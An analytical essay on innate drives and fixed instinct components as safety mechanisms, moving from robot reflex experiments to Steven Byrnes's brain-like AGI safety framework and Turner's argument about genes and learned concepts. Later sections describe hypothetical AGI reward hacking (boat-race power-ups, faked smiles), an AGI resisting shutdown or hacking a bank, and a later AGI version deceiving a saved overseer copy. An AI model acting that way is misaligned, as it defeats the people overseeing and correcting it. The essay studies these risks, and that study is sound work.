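Suppose a warehouse robot has an instinct that corrects the movement of its wheels, and this instinct has an excellent record. The owner then gives the learning network a second output, which lets it call other machines to fetch goods. The network learns that calling a forklift is quicker than driving to the shelf. One day, a forklift it has called drives through an aisle where people are working. The instinct does not intervene, because it corrects only the robot's own wheels and the robot has not moved.

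The mixing formula shows what is missing. If the new output is b, the agent's complete action is

(m · a_p + (1 − m) · a_i , b)

where a_p is the proposed movement, a_i the instinct's own movement and m the modulation value. No term from the instinct reaches b. Nothing in this example requires the network to work against its instinct, and the instinct is as reliable as before. The premise was true on the day the engineers tested the robot, and it became false when the robot acquired another way to affect the world.

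A cautious designer could disable every new output until an instinct has trained on it, but this would delay each new ability. It also would not prevent harm that builds up from steps that are each acceptable. An instinct without memory evaluates each moment separately, so it cannot add up a thousand small withdrawals from a shared water tank.

### When caution conflicts with the task

The wheeled robots that did worse with innate reflexes provide an unusually direct test of the last premise. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (October 2026), the roboticist Fernando Montes-Gonzalez simulated two e-pucks, cylindrical research robots 7.4 cm across. They had to find a circle of food 20 cm across in a square arena one metre wide. Each robot could detect the food only when on top of it. Each could also send its partner a one-bit signal, and the partner could sense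 which direction the signal came from.

A pair's score was the average fraction of a 60-second attempt that the two robots spent on the food. It included no reward for signalling or meeting, and no penalty for collisions. Both robots used the same recurrent network, which evolved for 150 generations in a population of 48. Its weights did not change during an attempt, so the robots could adapt only through the network's memory. The study therefore tests how reflexes affect a second evolved network, and provides only indirect evidence about a network that learns during its lifetime.

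The network controlled the wheels by itself in some versions, and in others it competed with innate reflexes in an architecture modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions. One reflex explored at random and another turned the robot away from the nearest obstacle. The architecture calculated a priority for each reflex and for the network from the presence of obstacles, the network's bid for control, and two simple internal variables called fear and hunger. Whichever had the highest priority normally controlled the wheels.

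Montes-Gonzalez tried three variants with reflexes. In the first, he set the priorities by hand. The second added a reflex that stopped the robot on food. In the third, 17 parameters of the selection mechanism evolved together with the network. He then tested the best controller from each run in 100 new attempts.

| Controller | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0.587 |
| Exploring and avoiding, priorities set by hand | 1 | 0.257 |
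| Exploring, avoiding and stopping on food, priorities set by hand | 1 | 0.336 |
| Exploring and avoiding, evolved priorities | 3 | 0.362 |

Even with evolved priorities, each robot spent 13.5 seconds less on the food per attempt than with the network alone. The three runs of each kind gave very similar results, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two variants with priorities set by hand had only one run each.

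The partner triggered the avoidance reflex because the robot's infrared sensors give about the same reading for a robot as for a wall. The sensors reach 7 cm, and two robots on the food are usually closer together than that. In the first variant, the reflex took over in 12% of the time steps on the food when the partner was near, and never when it was far away. The robots were on the food together only 4.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 49% for the network alone.

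This avoidance reflex preceded only 5 of the 46 occasions on which a robot left the food. Most of the loss probably arose elsewhere in the arena, where the reflexes took control in about a third of the time steps and interrupted the network's search. An innate behaviour can therefore interfere with a task even if it never opposes the task's goal.

In the third variant, evolution reduced the influence of the reflexes in all three runs:

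| Effect on priority | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on avoidance | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Obstacle on the network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hunger on exploration | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

With the values set by hand, an obstacle shifted the balance between avoidance and the network by 1.2 in favour of avoidance. The evolved values reduced this shift to 0.99, 0.63 and 0.52. Montes-Gonzalez interprets the changes as a consistent transfer of control to the network. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because if each of the 17 parameters drifted at random, about four would move in the same direction in all three runs. The evidence for the loss of performance is stronger.

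The scoring matters even more for safety. Because collisions carried no penalty, the experiment measured how much the avoidance reflex slowed the agents but captured almost none of the benefit of preventing collisions. Where a collision could injure someone, a delay of 13.5 seconds might be well worth accepting. The study does refute the idea that caution has no downside, and some of IR²L's agents got stuck between hazards, which is further evidence against it.

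The robots' signal is also relevant to the premise about other channels, because no reflex acted on it. In one run of the network alone, scrambling only the signal's direction lowered the score from 0.600 to 0.203, so a single bit from one robot strongly influenced where the other drove. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped signalling and scored 0.928.

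### What a fixed part still offers

A fixed instinct can still be valuable when its protection is incomplete. Suppose each violation has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. A robot using plain reinforcement learning, with 75.9 violations, would have a 47% chance of surviving its first round of exploration. That chance rises to 71% with the 33.4 violations that remained when MLIN's instinct guarded a random learner. Even this result, the instinct's weakest, would save about a quarter of the robots before the learning network has learned to avoid violations.

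A fixed part also keeps whatever protection it provides. Grbic and Risi point out that an agent may forget how to avoid hazards when it trains on a new task. Freezing the weights rules out this failure by construction, and this is the only part of the safety argument that needs no premise about the world.

The same property makes testing easier. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 situations, engineers need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. They can accumulate these trials over years for a frozen instinct, but strictly speaking they must restart the count for a learning network after every update. In MLIN's task, all ten inputs depend on the agent's position, so engineers could check the instinct's response across the surface quite finely with a grid of 10,000 points. IR²L's instinct also receives the proposal, and its hazards can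 be anywhere, so engineers cannot check it completely. They can still test it with deliberately bad proposals without training a bad learner.

Such tests can show how an instinct responds to the situations tested, but they can't rule out that the agent will meet other situations in deployment or have another way to cause harm.

### Letting the instinct change slowly

A natural compromise is to let the instinct change, but much more slowly than the learning network. Animal instincts change this slowly, over generations. Grbic and Risi also describe the instinct in their system as a "slowly changing" component, although it changes only in the outer loop.

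Slow change doesn't guarantee that the instinct will adapt. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, studied spider mites that preferred cucumber plants to tomato. In each of ten generations, they let 100 females from every population choose between the two. In some populations, only mites that chose tomato could breed. The preference for cucumber did not change, probably because the mites no longer varied enough in the genes behind it. At the start, the mites had reproduced about equally well on both plants, but by the end they did better on tomato and still preferred cucumber.

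The mites' choice also depended partly on the plant they had grown up on. Mortier and Bonte argue that a trap based on such experience should fade, because some mites end up on the better plant by accident and their more numerous offspring then prefer it. A trap based on an inherited preference can last much longer.

The designer of an artificial agent can choose how fast its instinct changes, but the same rate determines how fast the agent loses good habits and corrects bad ones. Suppose each relevant experience moves a modulation value 1% of the way towards a target set by that experience. A wrong value then needs 69 corrective experiences to lose half its error, and some of them may be accidents. Sixty-nine misleading experiences would also move a correct value halfway to a wrong one, so slow change protects the instinct from a brief run of bad data but not from a long one.

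A successful instinct is especially vulnerable because it prevents the accidents that would show why the agent needs it. As long as nothing goes wrong, the agent experiences only the drawbacks of caution. The mice that saw a harmless overhead disc for six days lost most of their fear of it, and evolution weakened the e-pucks' avoidance when the score contained no penalty for collisions. A slowly changing instinct therefore needs a measure of danger that doesn't depend on recent accidents, and that measure must either stay fixed or be corrected by something else.

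The designer also gives up most of the advantages of freezing the instinct. Test results gradually stop applying as the instinct changes, and what the learning network learned alongside the old instinct may also become outdated. Allowing only changes towards more caution would keep the instinct from weakening, but every false alarm would then have a permanent effect, and the agent might eventually be unable to move.

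It seems better to freeze the instinct while the agent is operating and periodically replace it with a new version that engineers have trained and tested elsewhere. This keeps the test results valid between replacements. The agent remains exposed to any new danger until the next version arrives, which is tolerable only if it can survive its first encounters with that danger. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life to respond, so it cannot learn from them.

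Szaz and colleagues propose changing the bridge to protect the mayflies, which die within hours of becoming adults. The authorities could lower and shade the lamps, resurface the road with a material that polarises light less, or install a row of weaker lamps near the water to keep the insects there. Similarly, engineers who cannot safely alter an agent's instinct can, in places they control, mark a new hazard with a signal that the agent already avoids by instinct.

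## Innate drives as a model for aligning general AI

Engineers can't attach a warning signal to every lie or broken promise. An agent can recognise these only through concepts it has learned, so a fixed part that discourages them must respond to concepts its designers could not connect it to in advance. People seem to manage this. They have to learn what a promise is, but most dislike breaking one, and this dislike appears to have some innate basis.

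Steven Byrnes thinks this ability could matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. He expects researchers to eventually build AGI from algorithms like the brain's, and he wants to know which innate drives would make it care about human welfare. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) summarises the latest revision of his series on the subject and argues that all human desires, including compassion and the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards.

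### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. Regions that learn this way form what he calls the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume. Genes specify its learning rules and general layout, but chance and experience set the strengths of its connections. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify what its circuits do, much as a programmer writes the rules of a tax program one by one.

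The Steering Subsystem sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem, as the evaluation network did in Ackley and Littman's agents. Squirrels and people have broadly similar cortical learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's rewards social status, so they learn different things. The Steering Subsystem can also produce behaviour by itself. Byrnes considers this a good arrangement for behaviour that an animal must get right from birth or that is fatal to get wrong even once, such as a mouse running from birds of prey.

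Steering circuits change during life. Byrnes distinguishes between plasticity in general and learning from scratch. A video game, for example, constantly updates stored values such as the player's health without learning to play. A steering circuit can similarly store how hungry an animal is or strengthen a drive at puberty. His division is therefore consistent with the finding that the mice stopped fearing a harmless overhead disc.

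The mouse's reaction to the disc also illustrates why Byrnes thinks each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. The visual cortex learns to recognise patterns, which may include an expanding dark shape overhead, but genes cannot determine in advance which neurons, if any, will store that pattern. They therefore can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit. Instead, the mouse has a second visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, where genes can specify both a crude detector and its connection to the escape circuit.

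Other senses have a similar arrangement. Taste signals go to both the gustatory cortex and a nucleus in the brainstem, and in fruit flies smells go to one area that learns and another that produces innate responses. The neuroscientist David Linden cites the brain's duplicate sensory systems as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would deliberately build two sensory systems into an AGI. Grbic and Risi's instinct networks follow the same principle, since they receive hazard readings straight from the sensors.

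### What separates this from the triune brain

The division resembles the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It describes the brain as three layers that evolved in sequence: a reptilian core, an emotional "limbic system", and a rational neocortex. Byrnes agrees with critics that the theory is wrong. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

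Byrnes assigns brain regions to the steering or learning subsystem by what they compute, regardless of their evolutionary age. MacLean put the hypothalamus and amygdala in the limbic system, but Byrnes assigns the hypothalamus to steering and the amygdala to learning. He thinks both subsystems are ancient and that the learning regions later expanded enormously. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning regions, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's.

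Byrnes also rejects the idea that base urges come from the old brain and noble ones from the cortex. A cortex can learn what the world is like by predicting its inputs, but this gives it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. He compares the cortex to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves and would never develop a concern for justice.

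This is why Byrnes disagrees with Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain in two but does not expect AGI to be catastrophic. Byrnes paraphrases Hawkins as arguing that an artificial cortex would be safe because it would have no drives of its own. Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A useful AGI needs something to direct its learning, and its safety depends on what that is.

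### Evidence from cell types, and the dissenters

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose that the two subsystems differ in how they grow. Neuroscientists once expected to find the greatest variety of neurons in the cortex, and one estimate put it at as many as 1,000 types. But when several teams mapped the whole mouse brain using the genes active in individual cells, they found the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types. Chen and Macosko summarise the pattern as

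number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

with k below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. Doubling the neurons thus more than doubles the number of types in steering regions, but adds relatively few in learning regions. Their explanation is that a learning region can grow by copying a general-purpose unit, whereas every innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in order and coordinate them with breathing.

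The maps are good evidence that genes specify a great deal of detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, because evolution could have set the strengths of connections between cortical neurons without creating new types of neuron. Chen and Macosko's interpretation also doesn't independently support Byrnes, because they thank him for the idea of the subsystems. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

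Other experiments link particular drives to steering regions. Researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating specific groups of cells in these regions, and electrical stimulation of the human midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. These results show that stimulating steering regions can trigger such feelings, but they don't show that the feelings originate only there.

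Researchers disagree mostly about the cortex. According to Byrnes, most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject learning from scratch because they believe evolution built specialised mental abilities into the cortex. Others describe evolution as a kind of pre-training that gives the cortex useful starting weights. The researchers Byrnes expects to agree with him include Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly.

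A newborn's clumsiness doesn't prove that its brain starts with random weights. Midler and Pan Vazquez's evolved networks began no better than random ones but learned much faster. Byrnes points out that fruit flies, and apparently the worm *C. elegans*, have separate pathways for innate and learned responses to smell. If evolution mainly supplied starting weights, he would expect a single pathway that begins with innate responses and then learns.

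### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem by whether people have them and whether an AGI could do without them.

| Category | Examples | Consequence for a designed AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to speech and faces | Developers must include them or the system won't become an AGI |
| B: all other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, pain, fear of spiders | Absent unless researchers work out how they function and developers choose to include them |
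| C: drives that no human has | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Developers can add whatever they can write as a reward |

Curiosity is necessary early on, because a system that has not learned anything yet has no other reason to explore. Once it has learned that exploring helps it achieve other goals, it will explore for that reason, and the developers may be able to turn the innate drive off. With curiosity alone, an AGI might study ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people entirely. Byrnes therefore expects developers to add a drive to attend to human language or activity, which they could build with an ordinary speech detector.

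The scheme's most consequential claim is that social instincts belong in category B. Byrnes's main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can understand ethics, make elaborate plans and master science without much motivation to behave ethically. He adds that the social instincts of people with autism or schizophrenia differ greatly from other people's and from each other's. These comparisons are good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require typical social instincts, but they can't show that it requires none, since Byrnes acknowledges that even sociopaths have some.

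If Byrnes is right, developers can build a capable AGI without working out how compassion functions. They will naturally use drives from category C instead, since the simplest way to make an AI that earns money is to reward it when the bank balance rises. Byrnes expects this to work until the AI is competent enough to borrow money, hack into the bank's website, or resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

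### Turner's argument that genes cannot reach learned concepts

Copying compassion from category B requires an explanation of how genes produce it. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a serious obstacle to any simple explanation.

Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. If the AI learns about the world, it will probably form a concept of a tree. To reward it according to how many trees it believes there are, the engineers would need a program that reads out this concept. They can't write that program before training because they can't predict which parts of the network will store the concept or in what form. The same problem applies to genes and the fear of death. Genes could make people fear death directly only by building a circuit that detects thoughts about death, but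 the location of the neurons that will represent death can't be predicted. Turner concludes the same about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, and of other people's status.

The argument still allows genes to specify responses to sensory input, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. A circuit connected to those cells could detect cute faces and trigger a reward. Turner concludes that genes specify simple machinery of this kind, and that most human values develop as it interacts with experience.

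Genes might be able to locate a learned concept if everyone's brain stores it in roughly the same place. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person is probably not where it would be in someone who can see. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others. He allowed that a more complicated detector might have evolved, and at first put the chance below 4%. After a conversation with a colleague, he raised his estimate of the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events to about 8%, and later cut it to 3%.

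One of the two main objections from readers of Turner's essay was that genes can start with a rough substitute for the target. Newly hatched birds, for example, follow the first large moving thing they see, which is nearly always their mother, and then learn to recognise her in detail. Turner answered that imprinting starts from something the bird can see, so the target was never inaccessible, and that he could not think of a similar cue for noticing that someone is cheating.

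The other objection was that evolution built bodily systems for fear, hunger and aggression long before the cortex expanded. The cortex learns to predict the states of the body along with everything else, so its concept of an armed attacker becomes linked to the old fear system. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this linking extends to abstract concepts.

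*The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes explain differences between people, to criticise the view that people learn most of their values. But heritable values are compatible with Turner's argument. Genes that strengthen the reward a person gets from others' approval could make that person care more about status, even though no gene specifies where the concept of status is stored.

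### How a learned predictor can find a concept

Byrnes accepts that genes cannot specify where the brain will store a concept, but thinks the brain can learn to connect concepts to innate reactions. He proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains many predictors, perhaps hundreds, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives signals from across the learned model of the world and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as salivating or flinching. When the reaction occurs, the Steering Subsystem sends the predictor a correction. The prediction goes back to the Steering Subsystem along a connection that genes can specify.

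A minimal predictor, far simpler than anything in the brain, shows why this gets around Turner's obstacle. Let cᵢ be 1 if the learned concept i is active and 0 if it isn't, and let wᵢ be its weight. The prediction v and the correction after an innate reaction of strength y are

v = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ

Δwᵢ = η · (y − v) · cᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Suppose all the weights start at 0, η is 0.25, and someone eats a delicious cake in a café, which produces a reaction of 10. The predictor cannot tell whether the cake or the café was responsible, so both weights rise to 2.5. On the next visit the person has only coffee, which produces no reaction, and the café's weight falls to 1.875. When the person eats the cake again at home, its weight rises to 4.375. After many meals and ordinary days, the cake's weight approaches 10 and the others approach 0. The genes only have to specify where y comes from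 and where v goes, and the result is the same whichever neurons store the concept of the cake.

Byrnes's own example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted to eat again ever since:

1. Over his lifetime, his cortex has built a model of the world by learning to predict what his senses will detect. The model includes cakes, forks and bakeries, but nothing in it marks any of these as good.
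2. He takes his first bite. The taste signals go to his gustatory cortex and, separately, to his brainstem.
3. Innate circuits in the brainstem respond to the taste and to his current bodily state. He salivates, his heart rate changes, and the circuits produce a strongly positive valence, a signal that marks the current thought as good.
4. The Thought Assessors had predicted a milder reaction, so the Steering Subsystem sends corrections.
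5. The corrections change the Thought Assessors so that the concept of eating this cake now predicts a strong reaction.
6. Two years later, the thought of the cake activates the same concept and produces some positive valence, although there is no cake in sight.

The last step can also lead to a plan. Byrnes assumes that the brain keeps thoughts with positive valence and discards those with negative valence. The Thought Assessors have learned from experience that an idle thought about something good often leads to a possible plan, and a possible plan to a decision. Each of these thoughts therefore has a higher valence than the one before, which moves him from daydreaming about the cake to ordering one. If he feels sick while calling the bakery, the Steering Subsystem responds negatively to the prediction that he will soon be eating, and he has to overcome some reluctance.

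The part about planning is the least secure. Vividly imagining the cake may activate the concept of cake more strongly than looking for a cash machine on the way to the bakery, even though looking for the machine is more likely to get him a slice. In January 2026, Byrnes revised his account to leave open what distinguishes a real plan from a fantasy in the brain. *Social agency* doubts that he is planning, and suggests that he has learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it. If so, the first five steps could still explain why he wants the cake, but they would explain less about how people pursue goals in new ways.

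### From cake to compassion

The predictor works for cake because the tongue provides a correct signal to learn from. A remark implying that someone is stupid can hurt them, but no sense organ detects the insult. An explanation of social instincts must therefore identify some innate signal that is correct often enough to train a predictor.

Imprinting is the simplest case. Goslings imprint between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually on their mother but sometimes on a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, after which the predictor stops learning and the gosling follows whatever activates it. But if the gosling's learned model of the world later changes, the frozen predictor may no longer respond to the mother. If the predictor instead kept learning from its own high-confidence outputs, small errors might accumulate until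 it responded to something else. Byrnes is unsure how serious either problem is in geese, but an AGI that kept revising its concepts for years would face both.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) makes a more elaborate proposal for people. It begins with innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of moving, which activate a signal Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Predictors then learn to activate this signal when another person merely comes to mind.

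Attention controls what the predictors learn. If a spider runs past someone who is daydreaming about a singer, a predictor that learned at that instant would connect the singer with alarm. The brainstem prevents this by first forcing attention to the spider. Byrnes thinks that when another person is present or in mind, the brainstem uses the signal to turn attention away from one's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that moment is likely to be one it attributes to the other person, so the Steering Subsystem can treat it as theirs. The subsystem doesn't need to locate the concept of that person in the brain, because the timing indicates whose feeling it is.

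Byrnes combines these parts into what he calls the compassion/spite circuit, which makes it rewarding when people we like feel pleasure and when people we hate suffer. He thinks the same circuit explains the desire to be liked, because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us. Their pleasure at thinking about us therefore becomes especially rewarding. In two follow-up essays in 2025, he called the two effects "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward".

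Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. Some of the evidence for the general mechanism is better. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone describes how young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. The activity of their dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, depends on how close each note comes to the memorised song. When the birds sing to a potential mate, these corrective signals largely stop. An innate system can therefore base its rewards on learned information and change them with the social situation, although this doesn't show that human compassion works in the same way.

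Marblestone also cites a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that builds one concept on another. The model starts with an innate detector for events in which one object moves another, and uses these events to learn what hands look like. It then learns to judge which way people are looking, using the assumption that they tend to look at hands. This supports the idea that a crude innate signal can train a predictor for something more abstract. But the more steps there are between the signal and the final concept, the more the result depends on a normal upbringing.

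One drawback of the proposal is that an exact copy of the circuit would make an AGI capable of spite. Byrnes doesn't recommend copying human instincts wholesale, and he thinks designers might well leave out the desire for status. However, nobody knows whether compassion would still develop properly if designers removed the response to enemies. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which might show which parts can vary independently.

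Byrnes also argues that a loving upbringing would not be enough, because experience can develop a social drive only if the innate signals that train it are already present.

### Why the right reward is hard to write

Most developers would probably want the AGI to have a drive to do what its supervisor wants. Byrnes includes this drive in category C but warns that no one knows how to implement it. A reward must be something a program can calculate, and no program can yet calculate whether the AGI is sincerely trying to help. A human judge could supply the reward instead, but people are too slow to assess all of the AGI's thoughts and couldn't understand many of them.

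The innate part need not be large. According to a comment in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, describing the reward circuits in human genes would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the circuits, but if a small innate program determines so much later development, a small mistake in it could also have large effects.

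Unlike evolution, engineers can inspect a network after it has learned. They could train an AI's model of the world first, then look for its concept of human welfare and attach a reward to it. Byrnes supports research on understanding trained networks but doubts that it can solve the problem alone. Some concepts may be impossible to interpret, and even if careful study can explain one, there will be millions. A brain-like AGI would also keep changing its concepts as it learned, so its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to check them, and a less careful competitor could overtake those developers.

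A capable learner may also earn its reward in ways nobody intended. Chen and Macosko give the example of an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but found it could score higher by circling endlessly to collect power-ups. Byrnes argues that this risk is inseparable from what makes such systems useful, because developers want solutions they would not have thought of, and no general rule separates a clever solution from a loophole. If a reward for making people happy relied on smiles, an AI could earn it by producing pictures of smiling faces.

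Chen and Macosko suggest that current AI systems lack the many opposing drives that keep animals' behaviour in balance. Having several drives might prevent an AI from pursuing any one of them to an extreme. But their own examples show that this protection is limited. People have many innate drives and still overeat refined sugar and become addicted to drugs, because the rewards evolved before these things were available.

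Byrnes's design also weakens the best argument for a fixed part, which is that learning cannot alter it. The Steering Subsystem's rules may be as fixed as an instinct network's weights, but some of the signals they act on come from learned predictors. If an AGI's concept of a person changed to exclude some people, the AGI could stop caring about them even though the rule that rewards compassion had not changed, and testing that rule alone would not detect the problem.

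An AGI that learned throughout its life could therefore be trustworthy at first and become dangerous later. Byrnes compares such an AGI to a newly elected president who wants never to become corrupt but has no reliable way to bind their future self. One precaution would be to save a copy of the AGI while it still behaves well and give the copy a veto over what later versions do. The copy would act much like an instinct network. Byrnes thinks the idea is reasonable, but warns that a later version might deceive the copy, or that the copy might hold back a version that had changed for the better.

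### Language models as a counterexample

Today's language models mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, although they have no Steering Subsystem modelled on the brain's. Developers first train them to predict text, then typically adjust them with a reward based on people's judgements of their answers. If this training is enough to make an AI helpful, innate social drives may be unnecessary.

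Byrnes replies that language models are different because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating what people have written, so they also acquire people's usual ways of interpreting a request. A language model asked to remove the memory leaks from a program will rarely delete the whole program, although this can happen. An agent that learns mainly from reward lacks this tendency to behave as a person would. In his view, the same reliance on imitation prevents language models from working things out far beyond what people already know, so developers can't keep the benefits of imitation in a brain-like AGI.

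The distinction between imitation and reward is sound, but it doesn't divide existing systems as neatly as Byrnes's reply suggests. The more a developer trains a language model by trial and error, the more it resembles the agents that worry Byrnes, and the less its earlier helpfulness guarantees that it will stay helpful. His claim about the limits of language models is easier to challenge. He wrote at the start of 2026 that they were far from able to found a company and build it up over several years without human help. That describes the models of the time, and later ones could close the gap. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's theory has little to contribute to AI safety.

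Developers could also combine the two approaches by using a trained language model as the Learning Subsystem and adding a Steering Subsystem that rewards it according to concepts it already has. This would avoid part of Turner's problem, because the concepts would exist before anyone had to connect a reward to them. Byrnes has sketched a similar plan for brain-like AGI and calls it "mediocre alignment". But once the model began to learn from those rewards, its concepts could change, and it would have an incentive to look for loopholes.
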